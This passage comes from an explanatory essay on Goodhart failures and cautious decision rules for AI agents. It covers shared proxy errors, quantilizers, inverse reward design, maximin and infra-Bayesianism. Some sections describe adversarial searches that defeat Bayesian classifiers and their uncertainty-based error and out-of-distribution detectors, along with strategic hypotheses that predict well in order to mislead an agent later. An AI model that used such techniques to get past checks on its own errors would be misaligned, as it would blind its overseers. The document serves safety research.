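The table shows what happens as the assistant searches more plans and picks the one with the highest mean. Here σ is 1, the errors are normal, and every plan is really worth zero.

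| Plans searched | Average error of the chosen plan's mean | Part that all five estimates share | Typical spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.45 |

The spread stays the same because, with normal errors, it doesn't depend on the mean of the estimates. After a million plans, the error is ten times the spread, and about 95% of it is shared. Penalising disagreement wouldn't help, because it would only favour plans whose private errors happen to be similar, and that similarity is unrelated to the shared error.

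Shared errors also make the choice worse when only some plans have them. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 1, and the assistant considers 500 unfamiliar plans with the errors described above and 500 familiar ones. For the familiar plans, the five errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.45, so the spread is the same but the error in the mean has a standard deviation of only 0.2. The plan with the highest mean is nearly always unfamiliar, and the assistant's choice has an average true value of about 2.3. An assistant that knew which plans had shared errors would usually choose a familiar one, with an average true value of about 3.

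The *AISC team report* describes a similar simulation, in which the proxy tracks the true utility for "safe" actions but not for "unsafe" ones. Most of the actions with the highest proxy scores are then unsafe, and expected true utility falls at those scores. An agent that knows how the proxy relates to the true utility can avoid those actions, but an agent that assumes the same relation for all actions cannot.

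### Searching for mistakes in image classifiers

Researchers can test for such errors more easily in image classifiers than in reward models, because a person can see that a slightly altered picture of a 7 is still a 7. Ordinary networks often misclassify images after small changes found by deliberate search. Bayesian neural networks, like the classifiers that Izmailov and colleagues studied, average over a posterior for their weights, and some researchers hoped they would be harder to fool.

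Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) proved a theorem that supports this hope in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*. Many searches follow the gradient, the direction in which changing the image increases the network's error fastest. The theorem assumes a very large network, unlimited data, an exact posterior and a prior that treats all networks that fit the data equally. These networks agree on real images but differ on images unlike any real one, such as a digit with a bright corner. For every network whose error rises as the corner brightens, there is an equally probable one whose error falls at the same rate. The average gradient is therefore zero and gives the search no direction to follow.

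A change can be harmful even when the gradient is zero. In the earlier example of a noisy corner pixel, strong noise raised a network unit's average output from 1 to about 1.76. But very small amounts of noise have almost no effect on that average, so its gradient at the starting point is also zero.

Carbone and colleagues then tested real networks on 500 images at a time, letting each pixel change by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They approximated the posterior with the slow simulation method that Izmailov and colleagues also used. On handwritten digits, this network classified 97% of the images correctly after the more thorough of two searches for harmful changes, but only 85% after random changes of the same size. The researchers took this to confirm that the gradients had become useless to a search. But the random changes also showed that the search had missed harmful changes within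 the limit.

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code and found mistakes that had turned many gradients into zeros. In their corrected test, accuracy after the more thorough search was about 2% rather than 97%. For a network with an approximation to the posterior that needs less computation, it was below 0.1% rather than 94%. They do not dispute the theorem, but it describes a limit that no real network reaches, and Carbone and colleagues had themselves warned that nobody can tell how close a given network is to that limit.

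Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks, using four approximations to the posterior and three image datasets. On digits, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 0.6% for the network based on slow simulation and to 1.1% for an ordinary network. Guessing would have scored 10%. The other approximations and datasets gave similar results, with no significant advantage for the Bayesian networks.

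A classifier could still avoid errors if its uncertainty identified the images it was likely to misclassify, since those could be rejected. To test this, Feng and colleagues used a set of digit images, half of them altered, and rejected those on which each network was most uncertain. The table gives the average accuracy on the remaining images as the share rejected rose from 0% to 99%. If a network misclassifies every altered image, perfect detection scores 87.5, rejecting images at random scores 50, and the worst possible score is 12.5.

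| Approximation to the posterior | Random noise | Search for errors | Search for errors with low uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow simulation | 100 | 63 | 60 |
| Dropout | 100 | 25 | 27 |
| Variational, over weights | 100 | 35 | 20 |
| Variational, over functions | 99 | 39 | 18 |

The search for errors did a great deal of harm, while random noise of comparable size did almost none. With the three approximations that need less computation, the networks were more confident about the altered images than about the real ones, even though the search was not designed to target their uncertainty. The slow simulation is the closest approximation to the posterior, and it kept some useful information, since it did better than random rejection here, but it scored only 48 on pictures of clothing.

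Searches could also defeat a test for off-distribution images. The researchers altered pictures of clothing to lower the uncertainty of networks trained on digits. With the approximations that took less compute, the test then mostly rejected the real digits and kept the clothing. An agent that asks for help whenever it is uncertain would need an uncertainty signal that stays more reliable under its own search.

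These experiments are only an analogy for planning. The searches were designed to find errors, whereas an agent looks for high-scoring plans and finds errors only where they raise the score. But an agent can consider plans unlike anything familiar, while each search had to stay close to a real image. The searches had full access to the network, just as an agent has full access to its own beliefs.

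Later work has not supported the claim that Bayesian neural networks are inherently robust. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, showed that small input changes can shift both a Bayesian model's predictions and its stated uncertainty, including in models that predict quantities. The prior may make some difference, since in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), networks with a normal prior were less robust than some others on a small breast cancer dataset. But that test used a one-step search, and such searches missed many of the errors that Feng and colleagues found with longer ones.

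### Opponents who respond to the agent

The errors discussed so far existed before the agent began to search. An opponent can also create errors by responding to how the agent chooses. If authors learn that the department's assistant favours drafts with long reference lists, they will lengthen their lists.

A comment on *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* gives an example of this with landmines. An opponent has a limited number of mines, some of them duds, and places them to maximise the chance that a vehicle sets one off. Suppose there are two roads and one mine, which would go off under the vehicle 90% of the time on the hard road and 60% on the soft one. A driver who thinks the mine is equally likely to be on either road estimates the risk as 45% on the hard road and 30% on the soft one, so takes the soft road. An opponent who can predict this will mine the soft road, so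 the real risk is 60%.

The driver does better by choosing at random, taking the hard road 40% of the time. The risk is then 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% if the mine is on the hard road and 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% if it is on the soft one. The opponent gains nothing from knowing the driver's method, as long as the random choice itself stays secret.

This is why Demski argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that overcoming adversarial Goodhart failures seems to require randomisation. An agent that treats the mine's position as a fixed unknown has no reason to randomise, because choosing between two roads at random is never safer than taking the safer road. It has a reason only if it models how its own predictability affects the opponent.

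Armstrong's post contains a general answer to objections of this kind. Designers can learn from any good argument against the Bayesian average how bad some problem is and how much they would give up to avoid it, and they can include that information in the average. Suppose the driver gives probability x to an opponent who can predict the driver's method, and 1 − x to a mine laid at random. The risk on the soft road is 0.3 + 0.3x, while the random method always has a risk of 36%. The driver should therefore randomise if x is above 20% and take the soft road otherwise. A driver who always randomised would accept an extra risk of 6 percentage points even when there was no opponent.

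Demski agrees that such reasoning is more or less Bayesian, and objects only that the simple proposal to be uncertain about goals doesn't include it. An agent that reasons this way needs a model of its opponents as well as a model of human values, and it can get either one wrong.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, tested how much an explicit model of the opponent helps. They use a probability distribution over the ways an attacker might alter an image, and train the network to expect such alterations. Without this defence, a Bayesian network's accuracy on digits fell from 96% to 6% under a strong search for damaging alterations. The accuracy of a network trained against a mixture of several kinds of attack fell from 97% to 70%. The mixture requires assumptions about what attackers will do, but accuracy was still 60% for a network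 trained against a second network that learned to attack it.

Another version of the defence infers which original images could have produced the altered one. It kept 81% accuracy under the strong search, but recognised only 89% of unaltered digits. In a simpler setting, *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) found that a posterior designed for altered inputs was consistently more robust than the ordinary one. These results support Armstrong's reply, since a better model of the opponent greatly reduced the damage, but even the best of these networks misclassified about a fifth of the digits after the strong search.

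### Hypotheses that act strategically

Some of the agent's own hypotheses could work against it. To make it likely that the truth is among the hypotheses, designers might use a very large set, such as all computer programs up to some length. Some of those programs would simulate other agents with their own aims. In theory, a simulated agent could predict the evidence accurately to keep its program's probability high, then give a false assessment of one important plan to further its aims.

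Before that point, Bayes' rule would not lower the program's probability relative to hypotheses that predict the evidence equally well, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's rival explanations of behaviour. A larger set of hypotheses is more likely to satisfy realizability, but it also admits more programs of this kind.

Strategic programs could mislead the agent only so often. Suppose the agent loses one bit each time it assigns the actual outcome half the probability that the true hypothesis did. If the true hypothesis has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the agent's net loss can never exceed 100 bits, however long it runs. But a single mistake could be enough to cause a failure if it can't be undone, and an agent that sees only a proxy may never observe its mistakes about value. The worry is theoretical. It doesn't apply to a short list written by hand, such as Armstrong's 1,005 variables, and it is unclear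 how much probability strategic programs would get in a larger set.

### A guarantee that does not need correct beliefs about value

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting the search itself. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. Taylor's agent, a quantilizer, starts with a base distribution over actions, for example the plans people would be likely to propose. It ranks them by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

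If q is 1%, the quantilizer is at most 100 times as likely to take any given action as the base distribution is. Expected cost weights each action's cost by its probability, so if costs are never negative, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 100 times that of the base distribution, and in general at most 1/q times. This bound holds whatever is wrong with the ranking, including errors that all the agent's estimates share.

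Suppose one in 10,000 of the plans the department's staff might propose would be disastrous, and that these plans get the highest scores. An assistant that searches a million such plans for the best score will almost certainly choose a disastrous one. A quantilizer with q = 1% chooses a disastrous plan at most 1% of the time.

According to the post *when to use quantilization*, if the designers know only that the base distribution's average hidden cost is at most k, no strategy can guarantee a better combination of score and hidden cost than quantilization. Any strategy that makes some action much more probable than the base distribution does would do badly if all the hidden cost fell on that action. The quantilizer's guaranteed value is its average score minus k/q. The table gives this value for scores that have a standard normal distribution under the base distribution.

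| q | Average score | Guaranteed value, k = 0.01 | Guaranteed value, k = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 0 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1.65 | 1.74 |
| 3% | 2.27 | 1.93 | 2.23 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.67 | 2.57 |
| 0.3% | 3.05 | −0.28 | 2.72 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | −6.63 | 2.37 |

With k = 0.01, the best of these choices is 3%. If the score leaves out less of what matters, so that k is 0.001, the best is 0.3%. Demski finds it appealing that greater certainty about the utility function makes it safe to optimise harder, and takes this to suggest that being explicit about one's uncertainty can justify only a limited amount of optimisation.

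The guarantee assumes that whatever the score leaves out can only make an action worse. Suppose half of the staff's plans have a hidden benefit of 100 and half have a hidden harm of 100, so the hidden effects average to zero. If the plans with hidden harms score higher, a quantilizer with q = 50% picks only those and loses 100. When hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee. But if hidden harms cannot exceed some modest amount, choosing the highest score may be better.

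MIRI adds that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. If an assistant with q = 10% chooses ten actions separately, a particular sequence of ten can become up to 10¹⁰ times as probable as under the base distribution. A disaster that needs all ten actions, and that staff would cause only once in 10¹² attempts, could then happen once in 100 attempts.

Maier and colleagues want a principled limit on optimisation because developers cannot tell in advance where further optimisation starts to do harm. A quantilizer's q is such a limit, but choosing it sensibly requires an upper bound on k that includes costs nobody has noticed. The base distribution also has to be safe. If 5% of the staff's plans were disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 10% could choose a disaster half the time.

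## Planning for the worst plausible goal

A quantilizer limits the damage from mistaken beliefs by searching less hard. An agent could instead search just as hard but change its objective. Under the maximin rule, it scores each option by its worst result across the agent's value hypotheses and chooses the option with the highest score.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this rule to a simulated robot. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice expects the robot to drive over grass and dirt, and writes a reward function that favors reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then comes across lava, which Alice never thought about, so the reward her function assigns to lava is arbitrary. A robot that maximizes the function as written may drive through it.

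### The written reward as evidence

The proposed robot treats Alice's reward function as evidence about the reward she intended. Its observation model is

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the value, by the intended reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. This is Boltzmann rationality again, applied to the choice of a reward function, and β measures how good Alice is at writing them. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a candidate w for the intended reward is then proportional to

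P(w) × exp(βV) / Z(w),

where Z(w) adds up exp(βV) over all the reward functions that Alice might have written.

Suppose the designer could have written only two proxies, one that penalises grass and one that ignores it. If she dislikes grass, the penalty leads to behaviour worth 5 to her, and ignoring grass leads to behaviour worth 3. If she doesn't mind grass, the penalty leads to behaviour worth 4, because it causes detours, and ignoring grass leads to behaviour worth 5. With β = 1, she writes the penalty 88% of the time if she dislikes grass and 27% of the time if she doesn't mind it. A robot that starts at 50:50 and sees that she wrote the penalty becomes 77% confident that she dislikes grass.

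The robot learns nothing about lava in this way because the training environment contains none. V and Z(w) are the same whatever lava is worth, so the probabilities for lava stay at their prior values, and the robot's treatment of lava depends entirely on that prior. The robot can therefore tell that Alice's number for lava, unlike her number for grass, carries no information about what she wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, states that the method assumes nothing about the true reward except a prior and a workable way to approximate the posterior.

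Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the robot on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. The researchers compared how often this robot and one that took the written reward literally drove over lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. In another, it had two sensors that agreed during training, but after training, lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. The literal robot could mistake lava squares for the target, while the proposed robot went to a target that both sensors identified. In both versions, the proposed robot avoided lava much more reliably.

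Two harder versions had no lava indicator, only 50 sensor readings for each square. The proposed robot still avoided lava well when it used the readings directly. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The proposed robot had a harder inference because it reasoned from behaviour planned on the labels, which are not a linear function of the readings.

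Lava changed the sensor readings in all these tests. The method could not have detected a harm that left the readings unchanged, just as a reward model cannot detect invented references that its features don't capture. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that the prior must include a reasonable approximation to the true reward, so the robot still needs something close to realizability.

### Crossing the lava or going round

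Inferring the right uncertainty would not have been enough, because an agent that maximises expected value plans with the mean reward. Suppose lava is worth either −10 or +10, and a shortcut through it saves time worth 2 points.

| Action | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth +10 | Average at 50:50 | Average at 65:35 | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | −8 | 12 | 2 | −1 | −8 |
| Go round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

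If the lava is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, an expected-value robot crosses it and a maximin robot goes round. If the probability of harm is 65%, both go round. The expected-value robot changes its choice at 60%, while the maximin robot always goes round because it ignores the probabilities.

Maximin also makes the robot avoid good surprises. If the unfamiliar terrain is really worth +10, going around it loses 12 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to solving this.

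Their robot takes the worst case over a sample of reward functions from its posterior, either for a whole path or for each square separately. Suppose a path crosses one lava square and one ice square. One hypothesis values lava at −10 and ice at +10, and the other reverses these values. The whole path is worth 0 under either hypothesis, so its worst case is 0. Judged square by square, the path is worth −20, because the robot uses the first hypothesis for lava and the second for ice.

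The more pessimistic square-by-square method worked much better in their tests. They suspect this was because the sample was small. To make the robot avoid every dangerous terrain, the whole-path method needs a single sampled hypothesis in which all those terrains are bad, while the square-by-square method can rely on a different hypothesis for each terrain.

Another difficulty with maximin is that it needs the hypotheses to share a zero as well as a unit, whereas averaging needs only a common unit. Adding 20 to every value under the hypothesis that lava is harmful does not change which actions are better under that hypothesis, or by how much. But crossing is then worth 12 under both hypotheses, while going round is worth 20 if lava is harmful and 0 under the other hypothesis, so the maximin robot crosses.

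Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several zero points, including the robot's starting position and its typical behaviour in training. Typical training behaviour worked best, probably because the test maps usually offered a path much like those in training. If the zero point is the starting position, a robot that is very unsure what is good tends to stay there.

### Ellsberg's urns

Economists have a general theory of such caution. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes situations in which many reasonable people do not act as if they had probabilities at all. Ellsberg took up the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risks that people can measure with probabilities and uncertainty that they cannot.

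*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) works through the best-known example. Urn I contains 50 red balls and 50 black balls. Urn II contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet on an urn and a colour pays $100 if a ball drawn from that urn is that colour. People usually value the red and black bets on the same urn equally, but they value either bet on urn II less than either bet on urn I.

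No prior explains this. If value is proportional to money, then whatever probability someone gives to red in urn II, the two bets on that urn must be worth $100 in total, as they are for urn I. So if the bets on urn I are worth $50 each, the bets on urn II cannot both be worth less than $50.

A person who has a set of priors and judges each bet by the worst of them may prefer bets with known probabilities. If the probability of red in urn II could be anything from 30% to 70%, the worst prior is 30% red for a bet on red and 70% red for a bet on black, so each bet is worth $30. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion.

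Gilboa and Schmeidler showed in 1989 which preferences lead to this rule. Besides standard assumptions, such as transitivity, they use two conditions:

- Uncertainty aversion: if someone is indifferent between two options, tossing a coin to choose between them is at least as good as either.
- Certainty-independence: if someone prefers one option to another, mixing both with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, doesn't change the preference.

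The urns show why a coin toss can help. If a fair coin decides whether to bet on red or black, the chance of winning is exactly 50% whatever urn II contains, so the mixture is worth $50 although each bet alone is worth $30. A sure outcome offers no such hedge. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone who meets their conditions chooses as if maximising

the minimum, over all priors P in a set C, of the expected utility under P.

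This rule is called maximin expected utility, and its severity depends on the set of probabilities the agent considers. If the probability of harmful lava could be anything from 0 to 100%, the robot goes round, as before. If the range is 40% to 55%, crossing is worth at least 1 on average, so the robot crosses. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) notes that the size of the set reflects both how little the agent knows and how cautious it is. An observer who sees only that someone values a bet on urn II at $30 cannot tell how much of that valuation comes from ignorance and how much from caution.

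Other rules give some weight to results better than the worst. One uses a fixed weighted average of the worst and best expected values. With the full range of probabilities for lava, a robot using this rule crosses if the weight on the worst case is below 60%.

The economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a smoother rule in 2005. Applied to value hypotheses, it chooses the action that maximises

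p₁φ(U₁(a)) + … + pₙφ(Uₙ(a)),

where φ is a function that rises more and more slowly, so losses count for more than equal gains. Suppose φ(x) is −e^(−x/k). At 50:50, crossing is as good as a certain loss of about 2.3 when k is 10, so the robot goes round. When k is 50, it is as good as a certain gain of about 1, so the robot crosses. With this φ, the rule is the same as the adversarial formula for uncertain reward-model scores, with k in place of β, so it too lies between maximin and the ordinary average.

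### The least favourable prior

A maximin choice can also be optimal for a Bayesian. Suppose the agent has finitely many options, may randomise between them, and has a closed and convex set of priors (one that includes its boundary and every mixture of its members). For each prior, a Bayesian can achieve some maximum expected value. The minimax theorem, which Kosoy states for two-player games, implies that the lowest of these maximums equals the highest expected value the agent can guarantee across the whole set. The prior with the lowest maximum is called the least favourable prior, and the maximin choice is among the best choices for a Bayesian who holds it.

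In the lava example, a Bayesian robot that puts the probability of harm at 50% expects a payoff of 2 from crossing. At 60% or above, it can do no better than the 0 it gets by going round, so any probability in that range is least favourable.

In the earlier example of two roads and one landmine, the least favourable prior puts the mine on the hard road with 40% probability. Both roads then carry a 36% risk, which is also the lowest risk the driver can guarantee by choosing at random. But a Bayesian with this prior is indifferent between the roads, so choosing at random is acceptable but no better than simply taking either one.

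The least favourable prior also changes with the options. If an agent can accept or refuse a bet on red from urn II at $40, that prior gives red a probability of at most 40%. If the same offer is on black, the prior gives red a probability of at least 60%. A maximin agent therefore makes each decision as some Bayesian would, but that Bayesian's prior may differ from one decision to the next.

### Building the caution into the average

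Armstrong argues in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that designers who have a good reason for using a minimum can do better by using that reason directly. If they know a theorem that limits how much the minimum can lose, they can use it to design a better average. In the lava example, their reason might be that most surprises on a road are bad for robots, so they can give harmful lava a probability of 65%. The expected-value robot then goes round, but it would cross if the short cut saved more than 3 points. A maximin robot would cross only if it saved more than 10.

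Armstrong's main objection to maximising the minimum is that it ignores such trade-offs. Suppose there are a trillion trillion variables, exactly one of which must stay positive for anything to have value. An agent that maximises the minimum will not let any of them go negative, even for a huge gain, although each has only a one in a trillion trillion chance of being the important one.

A maximin agent's losses can be unlimited. A world might be worth 0 under one hypothesis, because something necessary under that hypothesis is already missing, and a million under every other. A gamble would reduce the world's value to 1 under the other hypotheses, in return for a one-in-a-billion chance of raising it from 0 to 1 under the first. The agent accepts because the minimum expected value rises from zero to a billionth. If the first hypothesis has a probability of 1%, the average across hypotheses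 falls from 990,000 to about 1.

These examples count strongly against taking the minimum over every hypothesis, but less so against Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. If the designers know only that the lowest hypothesis has a probability between 0.5% and 2%, the worst expected value across that range is 980,000 before the gamble and about 1 after it, so the agent refuses the gamble. Armstrong concedes that the comparison was somewhat unfair, because the average was constructed carefully while the minimum just used the same functions. A minimum constructed with equal care would look much more like the average.

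Armstrong also grants that the argument is not fully proven and that the minimum may be safer in practice if people are too clever when they try to write down all their preferences. Designers may be unable to program an AI to correct for biases in their estimates of their biases.

This concession matters because the conversion requires numerical probabilities. The robot crosses if the probability of harmful lava is 55% and goes round if it is 65%, and designers who only have a sense that surprises are often bad can't tell which number to use. Gilboa (2014), in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, argues that rationality doesn't require people to have such probabilities.

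Brittany Gelb gives a harder case in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. Omega, a very good predictor, can ask Bob one of two yes-or-no questions. Bob thinks "yes" and "no" are equally likely for each. He may refuse to bet, but if he bets he wins $1.10 for a right answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. He expects to gain 5 cents, so he bets. But he would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can ask one he will get wrong. On average he loses 47.5 cents. An agent that considers every way Omega might choose the question, and judges each bet by the worst of them, refuses to play.

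Armstrong could reply that Bob left out a possibility he should have included. If Bob compared complete strategies and gave such a predictor a probability above about 10%, he would refuse too. This is a good reply once someone has thought of Omega. It is less help to designers who are cautious because they don't trust their list of possibilities, since they have no estimate to put into the average. They could use a least favourable prior, but to find it they would have to do the worst-case calculation first, and repeat it whenever the options changed.

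### Which hypotheses count

A maximin agent doesn't need exact probabilities, but it does need a list of hypotheses or priors to consider, and its choices can depend heavily on that list. Suppose the designers add a hypothesis under which lava is worth nothing and the detour destroys something worth 15. The worst result of going round is now −15 and the worst result of crossing is −8, so a maximin robot crosses. (If it can randomise, it crosses 60% of the time.) It would make the same choice even if the new hypothesis had a probability of one in a billion, which would barely change an average over the hypotheses.

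Designers could leave out very improbable hypotheses, but then the cut-off determines what the agent does. Sampling hypotheses from the posterior also tends to leave out improbable ones, but at random. A hypothesis with a probability of 1% appears in 63% of samples of 100 hypotheses, but in fewer than 10% of samples of ten.

A longer list can also stop the agent from acting. If the agent compares every option with doing nothing, it acts only when some action is better under every hypothesis on the list. Suppose a plan has a 99% chance of being better under each of 1,000 hypotheses, independently. The chance that it is better under all of them is about 1 in 23,000. An agent with nobody to ask would then do almost nothing, even where doing nothing is unsafe.

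Maximin also does not protect a feature that every hypothesis omits, such as the training of students, because neither the minimum nor the average depends on that feature.

### Plans that change after the news

A maximin agent can also make a plan and then abandon it when nothing unexpected has happened. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, give a simple case. (They are the mathematicians Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy.) An agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in, and it has no probabilities for them:

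- Copy: it earns 1 for naming the side that the coin shows and 0 otherwise.
- Reverse Heads: if the coin shows tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says. If the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

The table gives the expected reward of two plans.

| Plan | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

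An agent that doesn't randomise should plan to say "tails" every time. If the coin then shows heads, updating each environment by Bayes' rule changes nothing, because both made heads equally likely. Saying "heads" earns 1 in Copy and 0 in Reverse Heads, and saying "tails" earns 0 in Copy and 1 in Reverse Heads. The worst result is 0 either way, so the agent no longer has a reason to keep to its plan.

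Others can exploit such changes. Cheng (2020), in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, studies a sender who decides what information a maximin receiver gets. Earlier work had found that senders could do better with ambiguous messages than with ordinary ones. Cheng shows that this gain came entirely from the receiver's inconsistency over time.

The same inconsistency can lead an agent to refuse free information. Suppose it holds a bet that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and it can exchange the bet for $40 at any time. The bet is worth $50, so the agent keeps it. Someone has drawn a ball from urn II, where the probability of red is between 30% and 70%. They offer to tell the agent whether the coin and the ball "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black.

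The probability of heads now equals the probability of red if they match, and the probability of black if they don't. Either way it could be as low as 30%, so the agent values the bet at $30 and exchanges it for $40. An agent that foresaw this would pay up to $10 not to be told whether they match.

An agent can avoid this by choosing its response to every answer in advance and keeping to it, as the maximin agent modeled in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) does. Such an agent can always plan to ignore what it hears, so free information cannot make it worse off. In the example, it would plan to keep the bet whatever the answer.

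Another remedy is to enlarge the set of possibilities. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) shows that maximin preferences are consistent over time if the set of priors is "rectangular". Roughly, a rectangular set contains every combination of what might hold after one observation with what might hold after another. In the coin example, the agent would have to allow for an environment that works like Copy after heads and like Reverse Heads after tails. It would then no longer change its mind, but both plans in the table would guarantee only 0.25, half of what it could guarantee before.

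### Infra-Bayesianism

Appel and Kosoy's theory, infra-Bayesianism, keeps the higher guarantee by changing how the agent updates. For each possibility, the agent remembers how much its plan would have earned in the cases that didn't happen. It stores a probability distribution μ over histories, a weight λ and an offset b, and values a plan f at

λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b.

When the agent makes an observation, it removes the histories that the observation rules out and adds their expected value to b. In the coin example, the agent's plan to say "tails" after tails contributes 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads, so these become the offsets once the coin shows heads. The heads branch keeps its weight of one half. Saying "heads" is now worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in Copy and 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 in Reverse Heads, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 in Reverse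 Heads. The worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", the same as before the coin landed, so the agent says "tails" as planned.

The theory also assumes much less than realizability. A Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe, so it is almost certain to be false of a world more complicated than the agent. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis may describe only part of the world, such as "every second digit is 0". Formally, it is the set of all probability distributions that fit the description. The agent needs one of these partial descriptions to be true.

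Gelb shows how badly a learner can do when none of its hypotheses is true. Suppose the learner assumes that a coin has a fixed bias, but the results come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long run, the learner gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that has just come up, but the next run contains only the other side, and more data never corrects this error. An agent that treated the sequence as unpredictable would not be misled, but it would not predict the runs either.

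An infra-Bayesian agent can give ordinary probabilities to several partial hypotheses, take the worst case only within each one, and average the results. Kosoy gives the example of a doctor who adjusts a patient's medicines every month. The chance of one symptom depends on the dose through a known formula with an unknown constant, while another symptom is unpredictable. The doctor can learn the constant from experience and assume the worst only about the unpredictable symptom.

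### What infra-Bayesian agents can guarantee

Kosoy's thesis and later work measure such agents by their regret, defined here as the difference between what the agent earns and what it could have guaranteed if it had known the best true partial hypothesis from the start. For problems with a suitable linear structure, Kosoy proves a bound on total regret over N rounds that grows roughly in proportion to the square root of N. With 100 times as many rounds, this bound is about ten times as large, so the bound on average regret per round falls to about a tenth.

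*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends this to tasks with several steps. The environment may respond to everything the agent has done so far, as long as it stays within one of the agent's partial hypotheses. If the task has S states and A actions and each attempt takes H steps, regret over T attempts is at most H√(S³AT), ignoring constants and logarithms. If the environment is not hostile, the agent can do better than its guarantee. But the algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy do not know whether an efficient one can achieve a similar bound.

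In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) built the first working version, for simple problems in which the state doesn't change. In their main test, an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. One gives 1 point 70% of the time, and the other gives 1 point 30% of the time. In a risky world, the 70% lever also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, but the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one. The agents in the table always chose the option with the highest current value.

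| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one whose prior was badly wrong. In mostly safe worlds, it nearly always pulled the worse lever, and the Bayesian did better on average even after losing 1,000 points for each catastrophe, a penalty that averages roughly 15 points per run.

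These results partly support Armstrong. The reported figures imply that pulling the higher-reward lever loses about 9.6 points on average in a risky world and gains 0.4 in a safe one. A Bayesian who knew which lever had the higher reward would therefore avoid it if the probability of a risky world were above 4%. The true probability was 99%, so the designers could have greatly underestimated it and the agent would still have avoided the lever, unless they were almost sure that the world was safe. Maximin helps when designers might be wrongly sure of that, but it gives up reward when the world really is safe.

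In another test, the levers' chances of paying could change at every step, between 30% and 70% for the first and between 40% and 80% for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second, which guaranteed it an average payoff of at least 0.4. It would keep doing so even if the first lever kept paying more, because an opponent could be using those payments to lure it into switching. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesians who were certain of one extreme case, but they acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would choose the same lever. They also report that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time, so it does not have the square-root guarantee that Appel and Kosoy proved.

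Appel and Kosoy's guarantee also assumes that the agent can calculate its reward from its action and what it observes. The guarantee covers an agent whose model of the world is incomplete, but not one whose reward is only a proxy. Alice's robot could drive over lava a thousand times and record exactly what happened, and its written reward would still assign lava an arbitrary number. The robot needs evidence from Alice to learn what lava is worth to her.

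## A cautious agent that can ask a mentor

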